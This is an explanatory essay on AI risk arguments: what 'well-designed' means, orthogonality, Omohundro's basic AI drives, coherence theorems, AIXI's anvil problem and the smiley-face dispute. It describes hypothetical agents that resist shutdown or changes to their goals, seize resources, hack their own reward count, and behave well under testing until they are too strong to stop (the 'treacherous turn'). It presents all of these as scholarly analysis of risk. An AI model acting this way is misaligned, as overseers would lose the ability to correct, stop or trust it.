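# What "well-designed" means for an AI system, and whether a badly built agent can be dangerous

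## Four meanings of "well-designed" and the argument that turns on them

People debating the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use "well-designed" and "badly designed" in several senses. This usually does little harm, but it causes real trouble in one long-running dispute about AI agents, which are systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on them. Some researchers and philosophers fear that a very capable agent could end up with a goal its makers never intended and pursue it at the cost of human lives, perhaps all of them. Some sceptics answer that a machine with the wrong goal is badly designed, and that badly designed machines mostly fail. The reply to the sceptics is that a machine can have a bad goal and still be well designed in every other way.

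AI research has no agreed technical definition of "well-designed", but four senses cover the uses that matter in this dispute. A system *runs* if it executes and produces actions without crashing, even if those actions achieve nothing. It is *competent* if it effectively achieves whatever goal it actually pursues. It works *as intended* if it pursues the goal its designers meant it to have. And it is *safe* if the whole arrangement, including the safeguards around the system and the access people give it, causes no unacceptable harm even when a part fails.

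### One robot, four faults

Suppose a company buys a warehouse robot and tells it to clear the floor. The managers want it to put stray boxes back on their shelves overnight. Here are four ways the purchase could go wrong.

The dead robot has a fault in its start-up code. It boots, crashes and stands in the aisle until somebody wheels it away.

The clumsy robot's software has the right goal, which is to put every box on its proper shelf. But the robot sees poorly and grips even worse, so it keeps dropping boxes and picking them up again. After it has run all night, the floor looks much the same.

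The literal robot sees, grips and plans well, but its programmers wrote its goal as "as few objects on the floor as possible". Tipping the boxes out of the loading bay is quicker than shelving them, so the robot does that overnight. It also tips out the pallets waiting for the early lorry, the stepladders and the fire extinguishers.

The unguarded robot has the right goal and plenty of skill. It weighs half a tonne, and the company fitted no emergency stop or backup sensor. One night its camera fails while a cleaner is in the aisle.

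| Robot | Runs | Competent | As intended | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | No | No | Pursues nothing | Yes, unless someone trips over it |
| Clumsy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if it is light and slow |
| Literal | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on which doors it can open |
| Unguarded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column doesn't follow from the other three. A robot that never starts is about as safe as a robot can be. The literal robot, with the same wrong goal in both cases, is dangerous if it has free access to the loading bay but only a nuisance if somebody locks the bay door, because then all it can do is make a heap.

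Software engineers have long drawn part of this distinction. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). They explain that a proof that an agent is correct has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". An agent with a flawless proof can therefore still fail in two ways. The assumptions may be false, as when the unguarded robot's camera stops working, or the requirements may be wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will dump the dirt, clean it up and dump it again for as long as the battery lasts. The requirement should have been about the state of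 the floor. No proof could have caught this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

The division of labour is much the same a decade later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, separates the problems of defining a system's purpose, building the system, and checking that it works as specified. A companion report on AI agents adds ten principles for managing them. Several, including least privilege (giving an agent no more access than the job needs), interruptibility and human oversight, concern the agent's surroundings more than its inner workings. These belong to the "safe" sense of "well-designed", and a company could neglect all of them while building an agent with a perfect goal.

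Misuse is the other reason an AI system that works as intended may not be safe. For example, a robot that does exactly what its owner intends is a worry if the owner intends to block the fire exits. Giving an AI system the right goal is usually called *alignment*. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system capable of most kinds of task) poses catastrophic risks, and that an aligned one creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse worse.

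The word "alignment" is ambiguous in much the same way as "well-designed". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three concepts of alignment in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under Task Reliability, a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs, so the clumsy robot and the literal robot are both misaligned. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, so only the literal robot is. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if, in its social setting, it makes undesirable trends worse. Someone who cares about Task Reliability wants language models to make fewer things up, but someone worried about takeover may object that this makes the models more competent without improving their goals.

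### What AI theory means by competence

The best-known general definition of intelligence comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). After reviewing dozens of definitions by psychologists and others, Legg and Hutter settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To let one agent face many different goals, they borrow the idea of reward from animal training. The environment sends the agent a reward signal that shows how good its current situation is, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Whoever sets up the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns reward.

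They illustrate the set-up with a game. In each round two fair coins land, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads will show. Exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the house instead pays for *wrong* guesses, the best strategy is to guess zero (or two) every time, which wins three rounds in four. An agent that works out either rule from the payouts and plays accordingly does well at both games, and both successes raise its score on Legg and Hutter's measure, regardless of whether the game rewards right or wrong guesses.

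The formal version adds up an agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that this definition is theoretical and can't be used directly to score a real agent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats it as one of several rival definitions. The formal version does state exactly something that most of the informal definitions share. They all involve success, which implies a goal, but as Legg and Hutter remark in passing, the goal "is not specified".

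*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the version of this idea used in practice, which Russell calls the *standard model* of AI. On this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People supply the objectives, and the machine finds a way to achieve them. A route planner receives a definition of cost and finds the lowest-cost route. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a definition of reward and learns to act in a way that maximizes reward over time. Russell points out that control theory, operations research, statistics and economics all take the same approach.

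By this standard, the literal robot is more intelligent than the clumsy one, even though the clumsy one has the better goal. The definition is reasonable, because a measure of ability should not depend on the choice of goal, just as a car's top speed doesn't depend on its direction. Russell objects to engineers using this definition as a recipe for building machines. He therefore calls the standard model a mistake, and would replace it with machines that pursue *our* objectives while remaining uncertain what those are.

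Russell also makes the stronger claim that a highly competent machine, combined with people who cannot specify their preferences perfectly, is enough to "assure catastrophe". "Assure" is too strong. The literal robot behind a locked door is competent and has a badly specified goal, but the only damage it does is a heap of boxes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more careful and make the severity of the risk depend on a system's capability, its autonomy, its access to the outside world and the safeguards around it. Russell would presumably answer that a sufficiently competent machine would get through the door. Perhaps it would, but that is an extra premise that needs its own argument.

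### The orthogonality thesis

The usual definitions of intelligence leave the goal open. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, because if intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, possible agents could sit almost anywhere on it. For example, we can imagine a brilliant machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on a particular beach.

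Bostrom explains why he qualifies that sentence with "more or less" and "in principle." A very unintelligent system might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, since complicated goals take up memory. An agent may also count as having a goal only if the goal is properly connected to how the agent makes decisions, which takes some processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And an agent that can rewrite itself may not keep the combination of intelligence and goals it started with, for example if it is clever but has an urgent desire to be stupid.

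Bostrom also restricts what he means by intelligence to skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so he doesn't have to settle whether some desires are irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because for his purposes it is enough that the man could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that would move any *fully* rational being to act well, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

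A footnote limits the orthogonality thesis to what is logically possible, which is the qualification that matters most for the dispute about design. The thesis does not imply that engineers who knew how to build a superintelligent machine could easily give it a goal of their choosing. Nor does it show that a clever machine will probably have a strange goal, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It would be true whether the processes that produce clever machines gave them good goals nearly always or hardly ever.

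### Malignant and benign failure

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorts the ways a project to build a superintelligent machine could fail into *benign* and *malignant*. Most are benign, such as running out of money or building a machine that doesn't work. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines a malignant failure as one that results in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Nobody gets a second try after a malignant failure. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, records that such failures also presuppose a great deal of *success*. The builders have to make an agent of unprecedented competence before their remaining mistake can ruin the world.

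Bostrom's paperclip cases show what kind of mistake he has in mind. John Danaher, a legal philosopher who worked through the book in a series of essays, discusses one of them in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A machine has the modest goal of making a million paperclips. Even after it has made them, a machine that reasons sensibly never puts the chance that it has miscounted at exactly zero, so it can always gain a little by making extra paperclips or building a bigger computer to check the count. Every part of this machine works except the goal, which includes no condition for stopping. The case also relies on instrumental goals, such as acquiring raw materials, which help with almost any other goal. Danaher admits that he does not know what to make of all this. He thinks nobody has a good standard for judging which outlandish possibilities become likely once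 a machine is clever enough.

Grace's notes suggest that whether a botched design ends up benign or malignant depends on the level where the error occurs. If a driver types the wrong address into a satnav, it will direct her efficiently to the wrong place, and the literal robot has this kind of error. If somebody wires the satnav wrongly, it will more likely not work at all, like the dead robot.

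This test is useful for a device that has a separate place to type the address. It is harder to apply to a neural network, which has no such place and acquires its skills and aims through the same training. An engineer can write down the reward used in training, but that doesn't settle what the finished network pursues, and it may be hard to separate the network's machinery (the wires) from its goal (the address).

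### The argument in three premises

The argument below reconstructs the sceptical case in a form that is easier to inspect. The blogger Alexander Kruel published a much longer version, and few sceptics would state it this bluntly.

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it is competent.
2. An AI system is competent only if it is well-designed.
3. A well-designed AI system does not pursue a goal that its designers did not mean it to have.

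Therefore only an AI that its designers meant to be dangerous will be dangerous.

Each premise sounds reasonable on its own, but they seem to use "well-designed" in different senses. In premise 2 it seems to mean *competent*, so the premise is that machines that work well were built to work well. In premise 3 it seems to mean *as intended*, so the premise is that a machine with the wrong goal has something wrong with its design. On those readings both premises are true by definition, but the conclusion does not follow because nothing connects the two senses. The literal robot satisfies both premises. It is well-designed in the first sense because it is competent, but not in the second because its goal is not the one its designers meant.

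Writers other than the sceptics also switch between senses of "well-designed". Russell, discussing what a villain might do, writes of "a poorly designed AI system that ends up destroying the world". He plainly means that the system is unsafe, since a system that can destroy the world is not incompetent. When Bostrom lists "design competence" as one basis for predicting what a superintelligence will do, he means its makers' success in giving it the goal they chose.

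Suppose the sceptic uses "well-designed" in one sense throughout. If it means *competent*, premise 2 is the tautology that only competent systems are competent, and premise 3 becomes the claim that a competent system never has an unintended goal. If it means *as intended*, premise 3 is the tautology, and premise 2 becomes the claim that a system is competent only if its goal is the intended one. These two claims are equivalent, so in either sense the argument depends on the claim that every competent system has the intended goal.

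If the orthogonality thesis is right, that proposition fails as a matter of logic, but it may still hold in practice. A sceptic can therefore argue from careful engineering instead of from the word "well-designed". Building a system competent enough to cause a catastrophe takes extremely careful engineering, and engineers that careful would have noticed a wrong goal, just as any warehouse manager would spot the missing fire extinguishers on the first morning. Bostrom doubts that engineers would notice a wrong goal in a superintelligence, since a machine that understood its situation could behave well under testing until it was too strong to stop, a possibility he calls a treacherous turn. Danaher thinks this move considerably limits what anyone can claim to know, because it makes good behaviour in tests much weaker evidence. The disagreement is now about how people build machines and what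 they catch when they test them, which a definition of "well-designed" can't settle.

Even if every premise is granted, it follows only that a catastrophically dangerous AI would be pursuing a goal its designers meant it to have. Concluding that its designers *meant it to be dangerous* requires the further assumption that a system with the intended goal does no great harm unless its designers wanted harm. The unguarded robot is a small-scale counterexample. So is any system that does what its designers meant until someone else misuses it, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended.

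Some also doubt Premise 1. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by misdirected competence from harms caused by incompetence, such as those from predictive policing software that learned shallow or biased associations from its data. Such harm is real, but it is much less clear whether incompetence could add up to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works better when there is no adversary. Its categories do not match the four senses exactly, though. It counts a case as misalignment only if the system *knowingly* goes against its developer's intent, and as a mistake if the system causes harm without realising it. The case of a literal robot that expertly emptied the building with no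 idea what the managers wanted would therefore count as a mistake.

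## Omohundro's chess robot and whether a badly built agent repairs itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that a sufficiently capable machine would find and remove the faults in its own reasoning, because they make it worse at achieving its goal, but would keep the goal itself. If he is right, an agent could start out less than competent and improve itself without coming any closer to what its designers intended. People who think a badly designed machine is too weak to be dangerous usually assume that it will stay as its makers left it.

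*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro argues that without special precautions it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a short talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

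The reasoning doesn't require the robot to dislike people. A robot that is switched off wins no games, so if it ranks its options by how much chess they lead to, it will prefer those that keep it running. More computers and more electricity would let it search more positions and win more often. Other people may need the electricity, but a robot whose only goal is chess gives their needs no weight.

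### The basic AI drives

Omohundro calls these tendencies *drives*, meaning ones that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word is slightly misleading because, as Bostrom complains, it suggests an inner urge. We wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, he points out, though most have good reason to do so. His own *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. A badly built agent may therefore have a very good reason to do something and never recognise it.

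Omohundro starts with self-improvement. A chess robot that finds a faster way to search positions will play better in every later game. A bad change could do equally lasting damage, so he expects such a system to study itself closely before it alters anything. He doubts that its makers could stop it from changing itself. If they locked its code away, it would look for a way around the lock. If they gave it a revulsion to altering its own code, it might build a second program to run the altered version.

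This takes a lot of skill, because the robot must understand its own software, write something better, and predict how the new version will behave. A less skilled robot that tried it might well end up like the dead robot in the warehouse.

Self-improvement also gives the robot a reason to clarify its goals, because later versions of it will need to know what to pursue. Its makers may have left the goal implicit in complicated code. If they want it to play checkers as well as chess, it needs some way to weigh one game against the other. Economists do this with a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to make their utility functions explicit.

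The robot then has a reason to guard its utility function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later text from Omohundro's website, describes someone trying to make the chess robot play checkers too. The robot resists because the change would mean less chess. To resist, it needs to know that it has a goal, that people can change that goal, and roughly what it would do after the change.

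In exceptional cases, an agent can have reason to change its own goals. A system with very few resources might accept payment for taking on a marketer's goals. A system facing an enemy might make itself want revenge, and show this to deter the enemy. Bostrom adds that an agent might discard part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was worth.

The robot's scorekeeping can also go wrong. Suppose a register in its memory counts the games it has won. If the programmers made its goal to maximize that number, the robot can increase it without playing chess. Omohundro compares this to the rats that refused food and kept pressing a lever wired to their pleasure centres. A robot whose goal is to win actual games would gain nothing from a false count. The register-counting robot doesn't work as intended, but it still has a reason to resist being switched off, because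 the number can go up only while the power is on.

Self-protection requires less understanding than the other drives do. The robot only needs to know that it has an off switch and that using it would end the chess. But if its only limb is a small arm for moving pieces, it can do little to protect itself beyond swatting at whoever reaches for the switch.

Finally, the robot has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. This reason applies only if the extra resources would help, and they would barely help a robot that cares only about beating one beginner this afternoon. To be a serious threat, the robot must also be able to take resources from people who want to keep them, which is much harder than knowing they would be useful.

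Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program could never begin to behave as Omohundro predicts. The program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its programmers gave it to search. Those moves don't include stealing a computer, so extra computing power would only make the program better at chess.

This is right about ordinary chess programs, which have beaten the best human players for years without interfering with their own power supply. Omohundro can reply that he is discussing a different kind of machine, since he defines an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to accomplish a goal. But then "sufficiently powerful" can't mean powerful at chess, because the robot needs a model of the room, the plug and the people as well as the board.

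Programs occasionally affect things outside the game without any such model. In one contest on an unlimited tic-tac-toe board, an evolved program won by choosing squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. But it had only hit on moves that worked, and a program like that would have no way to figure out how to deal with an off switch.

### The money pump

Omohundro's argument for self-repair begins with agents that waste their resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader gives it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent preferred each item to the one it gave up, but it now holds A again and is 3 dollars poorer. If it started with 300 dollars, a hundred rounds would take all of it.

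Economists and philosophers call this a *money pump*. In Omohundro's version, which doesn't need a trader, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better by their own standards.

He argues that to be safe from all such losses, an agent must behave as if it were maximising *expected utility*. This means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. If a chess robot values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, it should prefer a risky line that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses (worth 0.6) to a certain draw (worth 0.5). An agent with circular preferences can't do this, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A.

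Competition already pushes people and animals towards consistency, because their rivals exploit their mistakes. But it only pushes them to correct mistakes that rivals are currently exploiting. Omohundro thinks a machine that could inspect its own code would go further, looking for every possible weakness and fixing those that didn't require too many resources. Self-Aware Systems argues that if the chess robot is not yet fully rational, it has a reason to make itself more rational, because it will then probably get more of what it values.

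On this view, an agent will repair faults in its decision-making but keep its goal, because it uses that goal to decide what counts as a fault. The chess robot has a reason to fix slow search, which makes it lose games, but no reason to fix its indifference to everything except chess, which doesn't. Its makers may consider this indifference its worst flaw, but its goal gives it no reason to consult them. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore predicts the opposite, that a flawed AI would make itself safe by repairing its flaws.

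Omohundro's argument applies only to machines that are already good at repairing themselves. The clumsy warehouse robot would shelve more boxes with better eyesight, but it can't rewrite its own vision software. A defect can also impair the ability needed to repair it. So a sceptic can accept that capable machines would improve themselves and still expect most badly built ones never to become capable enough to do so.

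"Preserving the goal" is also hard to define when the fault lies in the preferences themselves. The agent in the money pump can stop its losses by reversing any one of its three preferences. Reversing the preference for C over A puts A first, reversing A over B puts B first, and reversing B over C puts C first. All three repairs work equally well, so avoiding losses gives the agent no reason to prefer one, and it has no single goal for the repair to preserve.

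A repair can also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so a trader could take all its money as easily as before. Grace suspects that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

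### What the coherence theorems prove

Omohundro's argument requires that *every* agent that fails to maximise expected utility be open to exploitation. The fact that some inconsistent agents lose money is not enough. Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" prove the stronger claim, but *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems they cite and argues that none of them does.

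The best known is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
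- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when we mix each of them with the same chance of some third thing.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem involves no traders or exploitation, though other results do. *Dutch book* arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they don't restrict the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none. It connects avoiding such policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility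 from avoiding vulnerabilities and overlooked completeness.

An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to do something when it faces two options. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still prefer neither, you have what he calls a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same number, and the egg with the dollar would then get a higher number than the album.

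A trader might try to exploit the gap. You start with the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers you the album for both. You have no preference, so you might agree. The trader then offers you just the egg for the album. Again you have no preference, and if you agree, you have lost a dollar for nothing.

But you can easily avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. You have already given up the egg and the dollar, so you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes an agent act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. If an agent is exploited because it didn't know what was coming, he blames its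 lack of knowledge and not its preferences.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered with a small theorem. If an agent can name a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Shah acknowledged that assuming the agent can always name a price also assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. By the end, they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

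This weakens Omohundro's claim but doesn't refute it. An agent with the A, B, C cycle can lose its money and has a reason to change, but an agent with preferential gaps may have nothing to repair. Thornley has since proposed creating such gaps deliberately, so that an agent has no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later.

Shah also has an objection that would hold even if every capable agent did maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any behaviour is consistent with having a utility function, because the function might rank exactly that behaviour above every alternative. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it did and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot has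 no goal in any ordinary sense and won't try to acquire resources such as electricity. The agent in the money pump could also be maximising utility, if we suppose that it enjoys swapping things and is happy to pay 3 dollars to do so.

The money pump therefore shows that something is wrong only if we assume that the agent cares about what it ends up with. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) builds this assumption into its set-up, which concerns an agent's values over the state of the world at some final time. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, but he argues that these reasons have to come from outside the theorems, such as from facts about how people build AI.

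Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour even when they permit it. Consider an agent that mostly tries to keep a house warm but sometimes undoes its own work. If it sets out to remove the inconsistency, it could in theory adopt a utility function that rates its past behaviour as perfect, but it seems much more likely to stop undoing its work. AI Impacts likewise thinks that greater coherence probably goes with greater goal-directedness. This seems reasonable, but it only tells us the likely direction of change, not how fast an agent would change or whether it would change enough to become dangerous.

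### Weak pseudo-agents

Some useful machines might never start repairing themselves. Grace calls a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising utility a *pseudo-agent*. Strictly speaking, every real agent is one, including people, because perfect maximisation requires impossibly large calculations. But pseudo-agents vary enormously in how close they come to maximising. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room near 68 degrees, and a cleverer one might open and close the windows. A machine much closer to a true maximiser might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees.

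Grace is most interested in *weak pseudo-agents*, which make some outcome much more likely while behaving even less like maximisers than people do. Her example is a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". If its designers chose the rules well, the house would get tidy. But the machine doesn't search for new ways to make houses tidy, and none of its rules leads it to think about improving itself. It might have thousands of small inconsistencies and would be under no pressure to remove them.

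Omohundro says his argument applies to any system that acts to accomplish a goal, whether it consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The house-tidier is a problem for this claim. It may tidy a familiar house very competently, so it isn't badly built by ordinary standards, but it lacks the kind of goal that would give it a reason to repair its own faults.

Grace imagines an economy full of such systems. One tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It makes strategic plans and forecasts as a person in that job would, and doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. Whether companies would build systems like this depends partly on what customers want. A system that pursues a goal is valuable because it can take over the high-level planning that a person would otherwise have to do. But if maximisers tend to cause trouble whenever their goal is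 slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid them even if nobody is worried about the end of the world. Many employers similarly prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

The obvious reply is that rules cover only the problems someone listed in advance. A house-tidier can manage a familiar hallway with them, but a system that has to complete a project over several days will meet problems nobody listed. It must notice when its first plan has failed, find another, and avoid undoing its earlier work. Customers who want long tasks finished therefore create demand for systems that keep adjusting what they do to reach a result.

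Training can have the same effect. Developers now train many AI models by reinforcement learning, rewarding results that pass an automatic check, such as a program that runs correctly. A model that repeats steps without making progress earns less reward, so training tends to remove that behaviour whether or not the model examines its own faults. The rewards provide the reason to care about outcomes that Shah found missing from the theorems. Because developers make the repairs through training, Omohundro's conclusion also depends less on self-repair.

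In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which most demand would be for systems that turn inputs into outputs, like the text generator GPT or the image generator DALL-E. Companies have since put a lot of effort into agents that carry out long tasks, so that version of her argument looks weaker now. Her more general point still holds. Nobody can tell by argument alone whether these pressures are strong enough to produce the degree of goal-directedness that disaster requires. Researchers can at least measure how consistent language models are.

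A company can also want an agent that finishes a long job without wanting one that cares about anything after the job is done. Training an agent to finish long jobs might accidentally make it care about what happens afterward, but this claim needs evidence. Grace thinks the market will probably settle on an intermediate level of agency. She expects that level to be higher than is best for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the customer.

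### AIXI and the anvil problem

AIXI is a theoretical agent that by definition makes the best possible decisions, but it could still destroy its own hardware. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, and it would get the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence he later devised with Legg.

At each step, AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that conflict with its experience so far and weights the rest by length, with each extra bit halving a program's weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs. Engineers can only build approximations of AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever finish running.

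AIXI ranks its options by a single number, so it has neither circular preferences nor preferential gaps, and Omohundro's self-repairing robot would find nothing to improve in AIXI's decision-making. But Hutter's definition strictly separates the agent from its environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The programs AIXI considers describe what happens outside it, and none of them contains AIXI itself, because no program can carry out AIXI's calculation.

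Suppose someone runs an approximation of AIXI on a real computer, attaches a robot arm and leaves an anvil within reach. The agent can learn that anvils flatten tin cans. It can also see the computer, but it can't represent the fact that its own calculations run there and would end if the computer were crushed. It may therefore drop the anvil on the computer if that looks like a good way to earn reward. The agent can't learn from experience to avoid this mistake, because making it once destroys the agent. Researchers call this the *anvil problem*.

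Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter offered a partial answer in 2016. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and we can read the total probability of this as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Death then counts as zero reward from then on. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids death because no reward is lower than zero. But if the programmers subtract 1 from every reward, the agent seeks death, because ordinary rewards then lie between −1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every outcome would make no difference to an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. They also found that the agent grows more confident of surviving the longer it has survived, even if the anvil has been there all along.

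Hutter's definition guarantees that AIXI plans as well as possible in the environments it covers, but nothing in those environments can affect the agent's own hardware. The chess robot protects its hardware because it knows that it has hardware, and better planning alone won't give an agent that knowledge. So an approximation of AIXI could be extremely competent by Legg and Hutter's standard and still be badly built for an environment where a falling anvil could destroy it. This flaw might get the agent destroyed, but it wouldn't protect people nearby from being harmed too.

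## The smiley-face and dopamine-drip machines

Stories about machines with disastrous goals tend to provoke the same objection. The machine is too clever for anyone to stop, yet it misses the obvious point of its own goal. Critics argue that a machine that stupid would be easy to switch off, and that one clever enough to prevent this would notice its mistake.

Two published disputes are about this objection. In the first, an AI that has learned to value smiling faces covers the galaxy with tiny smileys. In the second, an AI whose job is to make people happy puts them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure.

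### A machine that loves everyone

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed the first machine as a way to keep people safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued against controlling robots with laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are always ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, chiefly an unconditional love of all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into a far more intelligent machine, so that human happiness rewarded it and human unhappiness punished it.

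Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because this might reward the machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the proposal would destroy the world if anyone carried it out. He used it as an example in a chapter on AI and global risk, circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. The chapter distinguishes two ways of getting an AI's goal wrong. In a *philosophical failure*, the builders try to build the wrong thing, so they would do no good even if they succeeded. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who believes that communism would make everyone happy and builds an AI to bring it about. In a *technical failure*, the code runs as written but doesn't do what its builders think it does.

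The communist AI works as intended and is still unsafe, whereas an AI with a technical failure may be highly competent but doesn't work as intended. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because the communist programmer has combined a value (people should be happy) with a prediction (communism will make them happy) and hard-wired the result. If he had given the AI only the value, it could have found out that the prediction was false.

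Yudkowsky used Hibbard's plan as his example of a technical failure. Suppose engineers train a neural network on photographs until it reliably separates smiling faces from frowning ones. The training photographs included no molecule-sized smileys, and the network might classify those as smiles too. A superintelligent machine that took its reward from this network could collect far more of it by turning matter into tiny smileys than by pleasing people.

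### What counts as a smile

In a June 2006 email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a "poor implementation" of his idea. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a system that recognises human expressions better than we do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face. He said even simple neural networks can learn to make that distinction.

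Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a face, because a computer only has to compare the pixels. But he argued that classifying the pictures means deciding which ones count as smiles, and that the pictures don't contain this information.

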